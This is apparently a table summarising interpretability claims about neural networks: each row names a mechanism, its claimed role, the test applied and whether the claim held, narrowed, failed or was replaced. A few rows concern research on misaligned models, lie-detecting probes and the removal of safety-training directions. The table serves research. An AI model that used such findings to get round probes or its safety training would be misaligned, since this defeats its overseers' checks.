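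| Mixture of experts | Varying answers at temperature zero | Changed only the kernels | Replaced in Qwen3, open for GPT-4 |
| Writing token by token | Errors that pile up with length | Watched models do long tasks | Failed at current lengths |
| World models | Easier control | None yet | Untested |
| Massive activations | Predicting text | Removed them, then trained models without them | Narrowed to models that grew up with them |
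| Massive activations | Attention sinks | Removed them, then trained models without them | Narrowed to some models |
| Attention sinks | Poor results on long texts | Added gates, which also changed other things | Untested |
| Attention sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 | Following the prompt | Blocked them | Failed |
| Experts trained on hazardous texts | Answering hazardous questions | Deleted them after a cleanup | Held, but training restored some knowledge |
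| Signal-to-noise ratio of activations | Responding to steering | Compared models and datasets | Untested |
| Stable geometry | Responding to steering | Compared models | Untested |
| Fragility score | Losing refusals after training | Compared seven models | Untested |
| Flat minima | Doing well on new data | Rescaled weights, trained for flatness | Narrowed |
| Class-selective neurons | Recognizing images | Suppressed selectivity | Narrowed to early training |
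| Safety training spread over many directions | Surviving the removal of directions | Trained for a higher effective rank | Narrowed: failed at the highest strength |
| Flatter loss for safety neurons | Fewer unsafe answers | Trained for flatness | Held, with a small effect |
| Circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small | Choosing "Mary" over "John" | Ablated the other heads, tried new sentences | Narrowed |
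| Direction in one MLP of GPT-2 small | Choosing "Mary" over "John" | Patched the whole MLP | Failed, though researchers dispute this |
| MLPs in middle layers | Recalling facts | Edited facts at different layers | Narrowed |
| 16 heads in Alpaca-7B | Truthfulness | Trained edits to random heads | Failed as a location |
| Name features in GPT-2 small | Preferring a name | Removed them | Narrowed to a modest effect |
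| "Coffee" feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B | Writing about coffee | Tried a sentence about a coffin | Replaced: it responds to "coff" |
| Toxic persona feature in GPT-4o | Broad misalignment | Added and subtracted it | Narrowed to part of the misbehavior |
| Misalignment direction from one organism | Misalignment in other organisms | Removed it from them | Held for organisms made from one model |
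| Loss of the truth signal after reinforcement learning | Lies that probes miss | Trained probes on true and false answers | Replaced: the signal was still there |
| Sign-matching heads in bracket models | Following the nesting rule | Made attention uniform | Failed as a cause, held as a predictor |
| Features at the line break | Planning rhymes | Steered and patched small models | Narrowed: not found there |
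| Sparse features | Being the model's own units | Retrained autoencoders with new seeds | Narrowed |
| Induction heads | Continuing repeated patterns | Used several methods on many models | Held |
| Induction heads | Learning from examples | Ablated them separately from function vector heads | Narrowed |
| Matrix multiplication in small networks | Combining rearrangements | Compared explanations, proved accuracy | Replaced |
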